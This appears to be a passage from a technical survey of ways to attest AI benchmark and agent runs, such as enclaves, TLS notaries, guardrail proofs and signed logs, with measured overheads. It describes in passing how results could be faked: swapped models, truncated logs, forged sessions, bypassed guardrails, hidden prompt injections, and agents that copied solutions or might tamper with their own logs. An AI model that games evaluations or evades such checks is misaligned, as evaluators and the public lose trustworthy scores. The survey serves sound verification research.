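Zhou defines 12 attacks and tests nine of them with short automated programs. For example, the programs give the system a forged certificate or an altered tool and confirm that it responds correctly. Zhou says these tests show whether the algorithms are correct, not whether they would withstand real attackers. Two of the other three attacks plant instructions in material that the agent reads. The ledger does not stop these two attacks, but it can help an investigator trace them afterwards.

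A stronger test used seven attacks on the five-agent system, which made real calls to Claude models. The system detected all seven and raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs. By the formula for passed checks, 90 clean runs still allow a false-alarm rate of up to 3.3% at 95% confidence. The attacks were also easy to recognize. In one, the certificate named Claude Sonnet 4 while the agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system detected the mismatch. An agent that declared the expected name while calling another model would pass that check. In the one attack that required replay, the false output's similarity to the genuine one was 0.00, and the pass mark was 0.85.

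In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) describe a system with similar aims for agents that work across organizations. It checks the agent's identity and certificate, compares its model, tools and system prompt with approved versions, limits certain tool calls and keeps a signed log. They simulated eight organizations in one process on a single computer, though the attack tests used only two. They planned 75 trials for each of 14 attacks, spread over five models and five wordings. The share of attacks stopped rose from 43% without the system to 84% with it. For three attacks, they measured only the baseline and the decisive check and inferred the other values. For the remaining 11, the share rose from 40% to 80%.

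The results for a substituted model are the most relevant to evaluation. Without the system, GPT-3.5 Turbo could do the work in place of the approved model, and nothing stopped it. With the check switched on, the system blocked the substitution every time. It also blocked every altered system prompt, compared with 27% without the system. But these checks compared names and hashes inside the same process, and Nguyen and Husain state that they were "not signed reports". The simulation already had the identity of the model it was calling, so the experiment did not test whether an outsider could determine which model was used.

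The tool check in the simulation is weaker than Zhou's because it compares the names of the function and the software module, not a hash of the code. A developer could add a line inside an approved search function without changing either name. Nguyen and Husain have also released a package that sends reports from one organization to another, but their results do not come from it. The computer that runs the agent produces those reports, and the package cannot detect false ones if that computer is compromised. A developer testing its own agent controls that computer.

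The full set of checks took about 174 microseconds per request. The log exposed edits to existing entries but not deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the log should be, so an operator could cut off the last part of an embarrassing run. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) proposes registering entries in an outside transparency log to expose such cuts. Whoever holds the organization's signing key could also rewrite the whole log undetected, unless someone outside had kept a copy or a hash of the old one.

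EQTY Lab, a start-up, has demonstrated signed records for benchmark results. Its Verifiable Compute software works with enclaves on Intel and NVIDIA chips and links the hashes of data, code and results into one chain. Morrison, who works for the company, showed the records for MindEye 2, a medical imaging model, from training through benchmarking. The records identified the model's training data and indicated that the computing took place on Intel and NVIDIA chips in North Carolina. EQTY Lab verified the benchmarks without rerunning the pipeline, and the manifest it would give an auditor contains neither the model nor the data.

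Morrison puts the cost at 10% of the "compute asset", apparently meaning the cost of the computing itself, but does not break it down by training, testing and use. The figure is hard to compare with Zhou's 0.02%, which is a share of a run that used no enclave and consisted mostly of waiting for a model to answer. EQTY Lab both produced and checked the records, and no one tried to falsify one during the demonstration.

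## Laboratory prototypes that run benchmarks inside enclaves

A developer can sign a false record of its own test, but it should not be able to forge an enclave's attestation report. Since 2024, several research groups have built prototypes that run benchmarks inside enclaves. Their published results come from fixed sets of inputs, such as question-and-answer tests, without tools or network access, so they apply to models rather than agents.

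### Two forerunners

In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) present a platform meant to keep test questions from leaking into training data. They cite a survey estimating that researchers had exposed 4.7 million benchmark samples to OpenAI's models just by testing them. The platform offers five arrangements, which differ in whom the parties have to trust. The team timed three of them with Llama-2-7B. Each sample took 0.05298 seconds on an ordinary Nvidia H100 run by a trusted third party, and 0.05354 seconds, or 1.1% longer, with the H100 in confidential mode.

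The third arrangement uses secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method in which the developer and the owner of the questions compute the answers jointly without showing each other their data. It took 12.269 seconds per sample, about 230 times as long as the ordinary run, and the two sides exchanged almost 200,000 gigabytes for 5,153 samples. The most efficient systems of this kind also assume that both parties follow the protocol, which a cheating developer would not do.

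TRUCE was mainly about secrecy. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, wanted to make the claims in model cards checkable. Laminator uses Intel SGX enclaves, each of which does one job, such as training a model or measuring its accuracy, and then produces a signed statement. For an accuracy test the statement contains

*h*(*M*), *h*(*D*), *a*

where *h* is a hash function, *M* the model, *D* the test set and *a* the accuracy. The enclave hashes each file while reading it into protected memory. The machine's owner therefore cannot present one file for hashing and a different one for the test.

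In slides on the project, *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, Asokan reports that hashing and signing add 0.35% or less to the time an accuracy test takes. The baseline was the same work in the same kind of enclave, so the figure excludes any slowdown from SGX itself. The models were small classifiers, the largest with 14.7 million parameters. Asokan notes that SGX cannot run large language models efficiently because those models need a graphics processor.

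### The goals of Attestable Audits

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system designed to keep test questions secret while letting others check the score. It is also designed to let later users confirm that the model answering them is the one that was tested. The paper calls the evaluator an auditor and the test an audit. The design has six goals.

| Goal | What it requires | How the design pursues it |
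|---|---|---|
| Model verifiability | The attestation identifies the model's weights and code | The enclave hashes the model |
| Audit verifiability | The result belongs to an approved version of the test | The enclave hashes the test's code and data |
| Confidentiality | The weights and the test data stay secret | Each party encrypts its files so that only the enclave can open them |
| Transparency | Outsiders can inspect and rebuild the software | The operator publishes the enclave's software, build scripts and hashes |
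| Statelessness | Nothing from one session carries over to another | Each session gets a new enclave with empty memory |
| Output verifiability | Users can check which model answered them | The enclave attaches an attestation to each answer |

Schnabl and colleagues consider two kinds of adversary. A network adversary can intercept, alter or forge messages between the parties, but attacks that only block the service are out of scope. A physical or privileged adversary controls the machine and may copy its memory, return a virtual machine to an earlier state, or infer secrets from side channels such as timing. The design relies on encrypted messages to defend against the network adversary, and on the platform's isolation and memory encryption to defend against the physical or privileged one.

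### The three protocols

All three protocols begin the same way. A new enclave generates a pair of encryption keys and obtains an attestation report containing the public key. The developer checks the report to avoid sending its weights to an impostor, then encrypts the model so that only the holder of the enclave's private key can decrypt it.

The preparation protocol is optional. It exists because some enclaves are too small for the full model *M*. The enclave decrypts *M*, produces a quantized version *M*_q, and obtains an attestation that binds the two hashes:

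{*h*(*M*), *h*(*M*_q)}

It returns *M*_q to the developer in encrypted form and publishes the attestation in a transparency log. Anyone can then see that the model with the second hash is a compressed version of the model with the first.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could use this to deploy *M* while presenting the test of *M*_q as a valid approximation. The attestation shows only where *M*_q came from, so readers still need to know how much compression changed the score. On multiple-choice questions, counting only answers in a usable format, the 4-bit version answered 56.2% correctly and the 8-bit version 57.5%. The 2-bit version gave unusable answers more often.

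The audit protocol produces the score:

1. The developer sends the encrypted model, and the evaluator sends the encrypted test code and data.
2. The enclave decrypts both and opens a sandbox, a closed-off area in which neither the model's code nor the test's code can tamper with the rest of the enclave.
3. The test code runs the model on the test data and outputs a single overall result, *R*.
4. The enclave hashes the model and the test, and obtains an attestation for them.
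5. It publishes *R* and the attestation in the transparency log, then shuts down.

According to the text, the attestation in step 4 binds the model and the test to *R*. The pseudocode differs, because it passes only the two input hashes to the attestation function:

{*h*(*M*_q), *h*(test code and data)}

This is probably a slip, since the paper's own notation also includes a hash of the output. If someone implemented the pseudocode literally, the attestation would identify the model and the test, but anyone with access to the published score could change it without invalidating the signature. The listings also omit protection against replayed messages, which Schnabl and colleagues say a real implementation would need.

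Because the test stays secret, readers of the log see only its hash and have to rely on the evaluator and the regulator, who agree on the test in advance, for its quality. Transcripts exposed the cheated passes in Dreadnode's study of Cybench, but readers of the log don't get them, so any search for cheating would have to be part of the test code.

The inference protocol connects the score to everyday use. A new enclave downloads the earlier attestations from the log and includes them in its own first attestation, along with its public key. The developer loads the model, and the enclave shuts down if the model's hash does not match the one in the log. A user then sends an encrypted prompt *p* and receives the answer *x* with an attestation containing

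{*h*(*M*), *p*, *x*, *R*}

This binds one answer to a particular model and its test result. If the answer is harmful, the user can show it to a regulator as evidence that the test missed something, and the developer cannot claim that another model wrote it.

### Speed, accuracy and cost

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, quantized to 4 bits to fit in memory, on AWS Nitro Enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), XSum (short summaries) and ToxicChat (whether the model produces toxic text). For comparison, they ran the same 4-bit model without an enclave on two rented servers, and a version with full 16-bit weights on an Nvidia L40S graphics processor.

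| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary similarity score | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

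The introduction and conclusion of *Attestable Audits* give the prototype's cost as 21.7 times that of a graphics processor. That ratio is for the ordinary 4-core server, which cost $2.61, about 21.8 times the graphics processor's $0.12. The enclave cost $5.80, about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. A later passage correctly attributes the 21.7 figure to running the model on an ordinary processor.

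Most of the 48-fold difference therefore comes from the lack of a graphics processor. With the same number of cores, the enclave was only about 10% slower than the ordinary server. It cost 2.2 times as much per token mainly because a Nitro enclave takes its cores and memory from a larger server, part of which must stay available to the host system.

The enclave does not explain the lower accuracy either. Without the enclave, the same 4-bit model scored 52.6% and 48.6%. With 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so these results are consistent with no effect. The graphics processor ran the uncompressed model with a different context size.

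Even the gap between 51.4% and 58.9% may be smaller than it looks. The text gives the enclave's accuracy as 57.4% when unusable answers are excluded, and also mentions 54.6% for the graphics processor. The wording suggests that 58.9% is the graphics processor's score without unusable answers, but this is not certain. If it is, the gap is 3.2 points with those answers and 1.5 points without them.

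The prototype ran at 1.84 tokens per second, which was fast enough for short answers. At that speed, a summary of the median length, 38 tokens, takes about 20 seconds. Agents need far more tokens. Anthropic allowed Claude Mythos Preview a million per task on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which would take more than six days and cost $58 in the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with a confidential graphics processor to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold.

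### Moving the test to a graphics processor

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends Laminator to large language models by combining an Intel TDX virtual machine with an Nvidia H100 graphics processor. The two papers share three authors. For an evaluation, the machine hashes the model, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the test set and the resulting score. It adds an attestation from the H100, so the verifier can tell that the processor was genuine and in confidential mode.

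The list does not include the prompt template, the sampling settings or the number of attempts. A verifier would learn these only if the measured software fixed them or reported them separately.

A large test set may stay on disk, outside the protected memory, where the machine's owner could change a question after the enclave has hashed it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record at the moment the test uses it, and multiplies the results together:

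*H* = *h*(*d*₁, 1) × *h*(*d*₂, 2) × … × *h*(*d*_*n*, *n*) mod *q*

Here *d*_*i* is the record at position *i* and *q* is a large prime. The order of multiplication does not affect the product, so the program can read the records in any order and still get the same *H*. Each hash also includes the record's position, so *H* changes if someone swaps two records on the disk.

Attesting an MMLU test on three models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters increased the running time by 0.9% to 2.5% when the test set was in protected memory, and by 7.7% to 11.2% when it stayed on disk. Hashing a record from disk takes about 2.3 milliseconds, which is noticeable when the model needs only 27 to 41 milliseconds per record. On a translation test, where the model took seconds per record, attestation added at most 0.5%. The percentage added would be similarly small for an agent benchmark with long tasks.

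Chantasantitam and colleagues also measured a protocol similar to the inference protocol in *Attestable Audits*. With Llama-3.1-8B, attesting a single question roughly tripled the running time, from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds, mostly because the machine had to hash the whole model. In a session of 50 prompts, the same hashing added only about 11%. As with Laminator, the baseline already ran inside an enclave, so these figures exclude any slowdown from confidential mode.

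### The cost of confidential mode

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that an H100 GPU lost 4% to 8% of its throughput in confidential mode, with smaller losses for longer inputs and larger batches of simultaneous requests. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the newer H200, where moving data in and out of the GPU is again the bottleneck.

The most detailed recent figures are for Nvidia's B200. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran each workload on the same machine with protection on and off. A well-configured system lost about 1% to 3% of its throughput, whereas standard software with unsuitable settings lost 30% to 40%. Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from reports of small losses, but they describe the settings in enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

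They trace the loss to communication, since the calculations run at almost full speed. Each command to the graphics processor takes about 12 microseconds longer because the chip receives it over an encrypted channel. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands for each step of text generation, sending them one by one made the protected system take 2.4 times as long as the unprotected one. Recording the whole step in advance and sending it as a single command reduced the slowdown to 4%.

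Encrypting traffic between graphics processors reduces throughput further, and better software cannot remove this loss entirely. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four B200s and about 3% on eight. Encrypted traffic also removes a limit that Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025, that confidential graphics processors could not work together on one model.

Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation or starting the protected machine took. In the PAL\*M evaluations, attestation took less than two seconds. On current hardware, then, the enclave would add a few percent to the running time of a long benchmark, compared with the 48-fold difference in the Nitro prototype. Even a few percent can matter if an agent works under a time limit, because a slower model gets less done within it.

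### Reusable workflows and designs for particular users

Each of these systems has its own sequence of steps, so a new combination of parties, files and trust assumptions needs a new protocol. *Cove*, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, instead provides attested steps that users can combine into workflows with several stages and parties, such as running a confidential benchmark or letting two parties verify the capabilities of each other's models. The open-source implementation uses Intel TDX through a cloud service. Its demonstration ran a confidential benchmark from start to finish to test feasibility.

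TikTok's ManaTEE is an open-source tool for developers who want to prove a score to a partner or regulator without revealing the model. Sun and Choi explain in *ManaTEE* that both sides agree on a test script, which the enclave runs, for example with lm-evaluation-harness. The enclave then signs the results together with hashes of the model, the script and a nonce. Sun and Choi do not list a separate hash for the test data, so the attestation would cover the data only if the script identified it.

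They also say the report's nonce field contains a hash of the model. That hash is the same in every run, so on its own it would not show that a report is recent. They give no figures for speed or cost.

Bicakci's design for grant applications has not been built, so there are no measurements of it either. Its attested bundle contains hashes of the original application, a cleaned version, the complete model input and the model's output, as well as the enclave measurement and a timestamp from an outside authority. The cleaned version is necessary because an applicant could hide instructions to the model in the document, for instance as white text on a white page.

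The cleaning takes place before the application enters the enclave, so an auditor has to repeat it to confirm that nobody removed legitimate content. The web pages and files an agent reads can also contain hidden instructions, but the agent finds many of them only during the run.

### Attackers that the experiments left out

The prototypes show that a benchmark can run inside an enclave with tolerable overhead. They provide much less evidence about whether an enclave would stop a developer determined to cheat. Schnabl and colleagues argue that their prototype meets its security goals, but they do not report trying to attack it. For PAL\*M, Chantasantitam and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that checks a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. It confirmed that, in this model, an attacker who controls the host machine and the network cannot forge or replay an attestation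 undetected. This result depends on the Intel and Nvidia chips working as described.

PAL\*M also excludes side channels and physical attacks on the hardware. This may be reasonable when a cloud company owns the machine and has no interest in the score. But a developer that runs the test in its own data center has an interest in the score and physical access to the machine, and researchers have used such access to break commercial enclaves.

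An attacker might not need to break the chip, because the measurement describes the software as it was when the enclave loaded it. A flaw in that software could let someone later change the model's weights or redirect a request to another model. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, propose a monitor called EVOLVE to address this problem. The monitor sits in the virtual machine's firmware and checks the program's attempts to write outside its temporary working memory, as well as its jumps to code addresses chosen while it runs. A status value starts at 1 and changes to 0 if the monitor detects a violation. The attestation covers this value along with the input and output.

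On Intel TDX, the monitor made requests take 1.07 times as long for a decision tree and 2.13 times as long for a small neural network. Both are simple classifiers, so the slowdown for a language model on a GPU is unknown. EVOLVE also does not cover side channels or physical attacks.

None of these experiments involved the developer of a proprietary frontier model, although Trask and colleagues have since run a pilot with one of Google's Gemini models. The kind of test used also limits what the experiments show about agents. For MMLU, the evaluator has every question before the run begins, so one hash can cover them all. An agent's next input, however, depends on what its tools return, and some of that may come from the internet or programs outside the enclave, so no hash made before the run can include it.

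## Prototypes that attest an agent's tools, safeguards and network calls

An attestation of an agent run has to include hashes of the files that the enclave loads at the start. It also has to cover the web pages, program outputs and search results that the agent receives while it works.

### Why agents are harder to attest

Zhou hashes an agent's tool list separately from its program because the program's hash stays the same when the agent installs a new tool. Zhou points to this gap in BAID, which uses cryptographic proofs to tie an agent's identity to its code. Those proofs remain valid whatever tools the agent adds later.

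Many tools also run on computers that belong to someone else. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of enclaves for agents, describes a design in which the enclave holds the agent's software, memory and credentials, along with the program that checks its tool calls. The enclave does not protect external databases, tools and APIs. The model is often outside the enclave too, because many developers rent one through an API.

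A hash of an agent's software reveals less about its behavior than a hash of an ordinary program does, because an agent doesn't keep its instructions separate from its data and may obey an instruction hidden in a web page. Forough and colleagues conclude that no established framework yet protects an agent end to end. Much of the evidence they review comes from single model calls, and they think it only partly applies to agents.

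### Proof-of-Guardrail

A user chatting with an agent on a developer's server cannot see whether the advertised guardrail is running. The developer may not want to open the agent for inspection, because its prompts are trade secrets. Proof-of-Guardrail (Jin and colleagues, March 2026) addresses both problems by having an enclave measure only a public wrapper program that contains the guardrail. The developer loads the private agent into the wrapper afterwards.

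The team built it for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and answers messages on chat services, with GPT-5.1 as the model:

1. The developer starts the wrapper in an AWS Nitro enclave, and the platform measures it.
2. A start-up script in the wrapper isolates the enclave from the network and opens proxies, which are programs that relay traffic.
3. The wrapper loads the private agent, which the measurement does not cover.
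4. A local proxy provides the agent's only route to a language model. It intercepts every input, tool call and output and applies the guardrail.
5. The wrapper returns each answer with an attestation report, which contains the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the input and the answer.
6. The user compares the measurement with the public source code and recomputes the hash.

In an evaluation, a public harness could replace the guardrail while the developer's agent stayed private. The hash would need to cover both the task and the answer. In the team's Telegram demonstration, it covered only the answer, so a developer could have presented a genuine answer as the reply to a different question.

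The system passed all the tampering tests described earlier, but none involved a hostile agent inside the wrapper. The team also measured delays with two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, which looks for unsafe content, and Loki, which checks facts with web searches.

| Task | In the enclave | Without an enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 30% |
| Agent's answer, same test | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38% |
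| Loki fact check | 20.4 s | 16.0 s | 28% |
| Agent's answer, same test | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 25% |

Jin and colleagues attribute the delays to encryption and the network proxies. They give an average delay of 34%, which matches the two Llama Guard rows, but all four rows average 30%. Individual times varied widely, so the percentages are rough. Producing a report added about 0.1 seconds, and checking one took 5 milliseconds.

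The server with the enclave cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the $0.0104 server that could run OpenClaw without one. The enclave needs a larger machine because the whole wrapper, including its operating system, has to fit in memory. For an eight-hour Terminal-Bench task, the difference would be about $1.45, which is probably small compared with the cost of the model.

The attestation proves that the guardrail ran, but not that the answer is safe. Llama Guard 3 detected only 54% of the unsafe content in the team's test. Because the guardrail is public, a developer can also privately look for ways around it and then present valid attestation reports for harmful answers.

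Another risk is that the agent itself is not measured. If a flaw in the wrapper lets it run arbitrary commands inside the enclave, it could bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest that developers load only text, such as prompts, and no executable code. This restriction would not be enough for a coding benchmark, where the agent has to run commands. The harness would have to execute those commands in a separate container with no access to the wrapper or to the program that requests attestation reports.

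### What the enclave can prove about an outside call

Llama Guard 3 itself ran outside the enclave. To check an answer, the wrapper sent it to OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to companies hosting models. Such a call can use TLS, the encryption protocol behind "https" addresses. With TLS, the server presents a certificate to prove it owns the address.

A program normally accepts any certificate from a recognized authority, so an attacker who obtained a false one could impersonate the server. Certificate pinning prevents this by making the program store a fingerprint of the certificate or key it expects and refuse any other. If the wrapper contains this rule, the wrapper's measurement covers it, and anyone can check the source code to see which address the wrapper contacts and which certificate it accepts.

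The attestation can therefore show that the wrapper requested a Llama Guard 3 verdict from the real OpenRouter, but not that Llama Guard 3 produced it, because OpenRouter or the hosting company could have used another model. The same limit applies to GPT-5.1's answers and to the data behind Loki's web searches. Jin and colleagues let the verifier decide which outside services to trust.

This matters more in an evaluation if the developer runs the model's API. The connection would be genuine and the certificate correct even if the developer had put a different model behind the address, so an evaluator would still need the statistical tests or replay checks described earlier.

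### Notarized web sessions

An agent that runs outside an enclave can also prove what a website sent it, but it needs more than a saved copy of an ordinary TLS session. Both ends of the connection hold the same secret keys, so the agent's operator could write a false response and encrypt it exactly as the website would have.

TLSNotary, an open-source project of the Ethereum Foundation, prevents this by dividing the client's secret between two parties. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains the underlying method, which works as follows:

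1. The client and a notary jointly open the connection to the website. Each holds only part of the session key.
2. The client sends its request with the notary's help and commits to the encrypted response. Without the whole key, it cannot forge one.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the session without seeing the text.
4. The client shows a verifier the passages it wants to prove and can hide others, such as a password. The verifier checks them against the notary's signature.

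The website needs no changes. People often call this and similar methods zkTLS, after zero-knowledge proofs, but the name also covers versions that use enclaves instead. *πCreds* (2026) reports that several zkTLS systems are in production.

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) measures the overhead TLSNotary adds when an agent calls a model through an API. It compares TLSNotary with direct calls and with a proxy that runs in an enclave, relays each call and signs a record of it.

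| Model | Direct call | Enclave proxy | Notary, 1st message | Notary, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s |
| Ministral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s | 1.59 s | 6.03 s |

The delay grows because the client resends the whole conversation with every message, and the notary has to process all of it. By the 32nd message, a notarized call took 1.9 to 7.9 times as long as a direct one. The direct calls were timed on a single message, so these ratios are somewhat too high if direct calls also slow down in long conversations. A full 32-message session with Claude Haiku 4.5 took 136 seconds, while 32 direct calls would take about 58 seconds at the measured speed.

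Long agent runs face a tighter limit, which is how much data a notary can handle per session. Grigor and colleagues' own notaries could handle 64 kilobytes in each direction, or roughly 16,000 tokens of English text. The public notary accepted only 4 kilobytes from the client. They suggest having the agent summarize older parts of the conversation, but in an evaluation that would change the harness and possibly the score.

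The proof also depends on the notary. A developer who ran it or obtained its signing key could forge sessions, so an evaluator would want to run the notary itself or choose an independent one. The system does not prove when a session took place, so an operator can present an old proof or show only the sessions it likes.

Most importantly for evaluations, Grigor and colleagues assume that the remote service is honest. That assumption is reasonable for a search company with no interest in the score. But if the developer operates the remote model, the notary proves only that the developer's server sent a particular answer.

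The team used its system for a trading agent, with an enclave proxy for public market data and TLSNotary for the model. *TessPay* (2026) proposes requiring TLSNotary proofs of an agent's model and tool calls before it is paid. Neither project applied the method to an evaluation. The method is also poorly suited to agents that reach their tools through a routing service. According to *TrustedARI* (2026), either the router would have to see the unencrypted text or the parties would have to produce burdensome proofs about large parts of the session.

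### Recording proxies and allow-lists

The enclave proxy added about 1% to 20% to each call in those tests, much less than the notary. But the proxy handles the unencrypted text, including any passwords, so their secrecy depends on the chip. *πCreds* points out that if the model runs in the same enclave, a single attestation can cover both the data it fetched and the answer it gave.

An evaluator that runs the agent's container can record traffic for its own use without an enclave. It can send all connections through its own proxy and block every other route out of the container. *WeClawArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work for different users, similarly uses a gateway to record model calls, tool calls and changes to files and databases. The graders work from these records, and a run that bypasses the gateway does not count as evidence that an attack succeeded.

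For encrypted web traffic, a simple proxy can record the address and the amount of data but not the content. To read the content, the evaluator has to make the agent's software accept the proxy's own certificate. Software that uses certificate pinning to guard against impostors will refuse that certificate, which can prevent the evaluator from reading the content.

An evaluator can also use an allow-list, such as the list of permitted addresses in Harbor's network settings. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends allow-lists for tasks that do not need the open web. For tasks that do need it, the paper advises benchmark designers to timestamp the task and log every source the agent retrieves.

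An allow-list takes few resources to run but can be too broad. For example, agents can legitimately use GitHub for many coding tasks, but GitHub also held the solutions that a model copied in the SWE-Bench Pro project. Approving a model API could also leave a gap, because the provider's servers could search the web before answering. The evaluator's proxy would record only a call to the approved address.

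Network restrictions can fail, as they did at OpenAI in July 2026, so an evaluator also needs a record of the agent's traffic. Readers then have to trust the evaluator's record. A proxy running in an enclave could reduce the need for that trust, but only if the agent had no other route to the network.

### Attesting the remote service

Another approach is to make the remote service prove what it is running. *ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies this to tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard. An agent may have permission to use a tool, but the tool's owner can replace the program behind it between calls.

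ACLE-MCP therefore checks the program again for each sensitive call. A verifier examines the attestation evidence, and another service issues a short-lived permit that names the expected program, the operation and the allowed parameters. A gate in front of the tool checks the permit immediately before the tool runs.

In a simulated test with six kinds of misuse, each repeated ten times, the full system blocked every misuse attempt and allowed all legitimate calls. Checking the program only when the agent first connected blocked none of the misuse attempts. The full system raised the 95th-percentile delay for normal calls from 12.2 to 15.3 milliseconds, an increase of 25.7%.

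When the gate accepted checks up to 50 milliseconds old, it caught every simulated case in which the program changed after the check. With a limit of 500 milliseconds it caught 60%, and with a limit of five seconds it caught none. The exact figures presumably depend on the delays that the researchers built into the test.

Most of these experiments simulated the attestation, so they tested the permit system but not the hardware. Ding and colleagues also assume that nobody can bypass the gate, which the tool's provider controls. A developer that supplies its own search tool could open a second route to the tool that avoids the gate. The system also does not detect undeclared dependencies that bypass its controls, so a tool could still get answers from a hidden source.

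*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes TLSLatch, which lets a client check a remote service's attestation before exchanging data with it. The check added about 3 to 6 milliseconds to a one-kilobyte request. If a model's provider ran its API with TLSLatch, an evaluator could learn which software answered, not just which address. The provider would have to move the service into a confidential virtual machine, and the attested software would have to hash the model's weights.

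*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol, Sello, that requires less of the service. The service signs a receipt for each of the agent's actions, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a log. The agent never holds the signing keys, so neither it nor its operator can forge a receipt. In an evaluation, receipts from a search company could reveal missing or altered searches in the developer's transcript, much as Hugging Face's records provided a second account of the July attack. A receipt does not prove that the search results were correct, and the method works only with services that agree to issue receipts.

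### Agents with the model inside the enclave

Running the model in the enclave removes the largest outside call. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a prototype that puts agents and their model in one protected machine, using AMD SEV-SNP and an Nvidia H100. A policy states which tools an agent may call and can limit the number of calls. The attestation report covers the model, the agent's code, the policy, the input and the result. The user also receives a tamper-evident log of the agent's actions.

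These are many of the facts a reader of a benchmark score would want. The team ran Omega with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, but did so to measure delays. Each turn took 7% longer on average than in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, though Omega can reuse many of these results. Each input and output took another 0.2 seconds.

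The Omega prototype lacks the internal barriers that should separate the agents from the program that enforces the policy and writes the log, so the experiment does not show that Omega could contain an agent that tries to tamper with its own log. Bodea and colleagues estimate that adding the barriers would slow the system by no more than 0.03%. The attestation also does not cover websites and other tools outside the machine.

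The Trusted Model Environment (TME) provides a more detailed record of each model call. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, designed it for parties that want a model to work on their combined data without showing the data to one another. They used an Intel TDX virtual machine with an Nvidia H100 and tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each answer, the enclave signs

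Sign(Hash(π, σ_in, σ_M, *y*), nonce)

where π is the system prompt, σ_in the attestation of the input, σ_M the attestation of the model's weights and *y* the output. The system prompt was missing from the list of hashes in PAL\*M, the earlier design for language models.

Hashing the weights took about a minute, but the machine does this only once, at the start. An agent may make thousands of model calls, and requesting a hardware report for each would be slow. TME can instead create a signing key inside the enclave, attest that key once and use it to sign every later call. It can also combine several results in a hash tree and attest only the root hash.

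Attestation added less than 0.2% to TME's running time, even with a hardware report each time. The percentage is low partly because a second model takes 8.6 seconds to check every answer for private information, while the answer itself takes 2 to 3 seconds. In one test with two parties, attestation took about 20 milliseconds in total, which would be 1% of a two-second answer without the privacy check. These figures also exclude the overhead of confidential mode, because the baseline already ran in an enclave.

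If the second model finds private information, it rewrites the answer, which takes another 29 seconds. TME also retrains the main model to resist attempts to extract private information. In one application, these protections cut the success rate of hostile queries from 57–100% to about 1%, counting only word-for-word leaks. They also lowered accuracy on general-knowledge questions by 0.6 to 5.3 points. An evaluator would probably have to turn the protections off to measure the developer's original model.

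Duddu and He did not give the models any tools. An agent built on TME would no longer depend on a remote model, but its web searches would still go to servers outside the enclave. A company with a proprietary model would also have to load its weights into the attested machine.

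## The first pilots with outside evaluators and a proprietary model

In the summer of 2026, Google loaded the weights of a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, into an attested machine. Two outside organizations tested the model there with questions they wanted to keep secret from Google. An earlier trial of the method, in 2024, used a public model and public data.

### The 2024 trial

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran the trial with staff from Anthropic and from AISI, then called the UK AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe it in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio stood in for AISI's confidential tests. The enclave was a machine on Microsoft's cloud with AMD SEV-SNP and an Nvidia H100. A researcher wrote the test code using mock versions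 of the model and the data, both organizations approved the code, and the enclave ran it on the real versions.

With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total. People spent the rest preparing and approving the computation. The team also planned to assess how long each organization took to authorize its participation, but published no figure.

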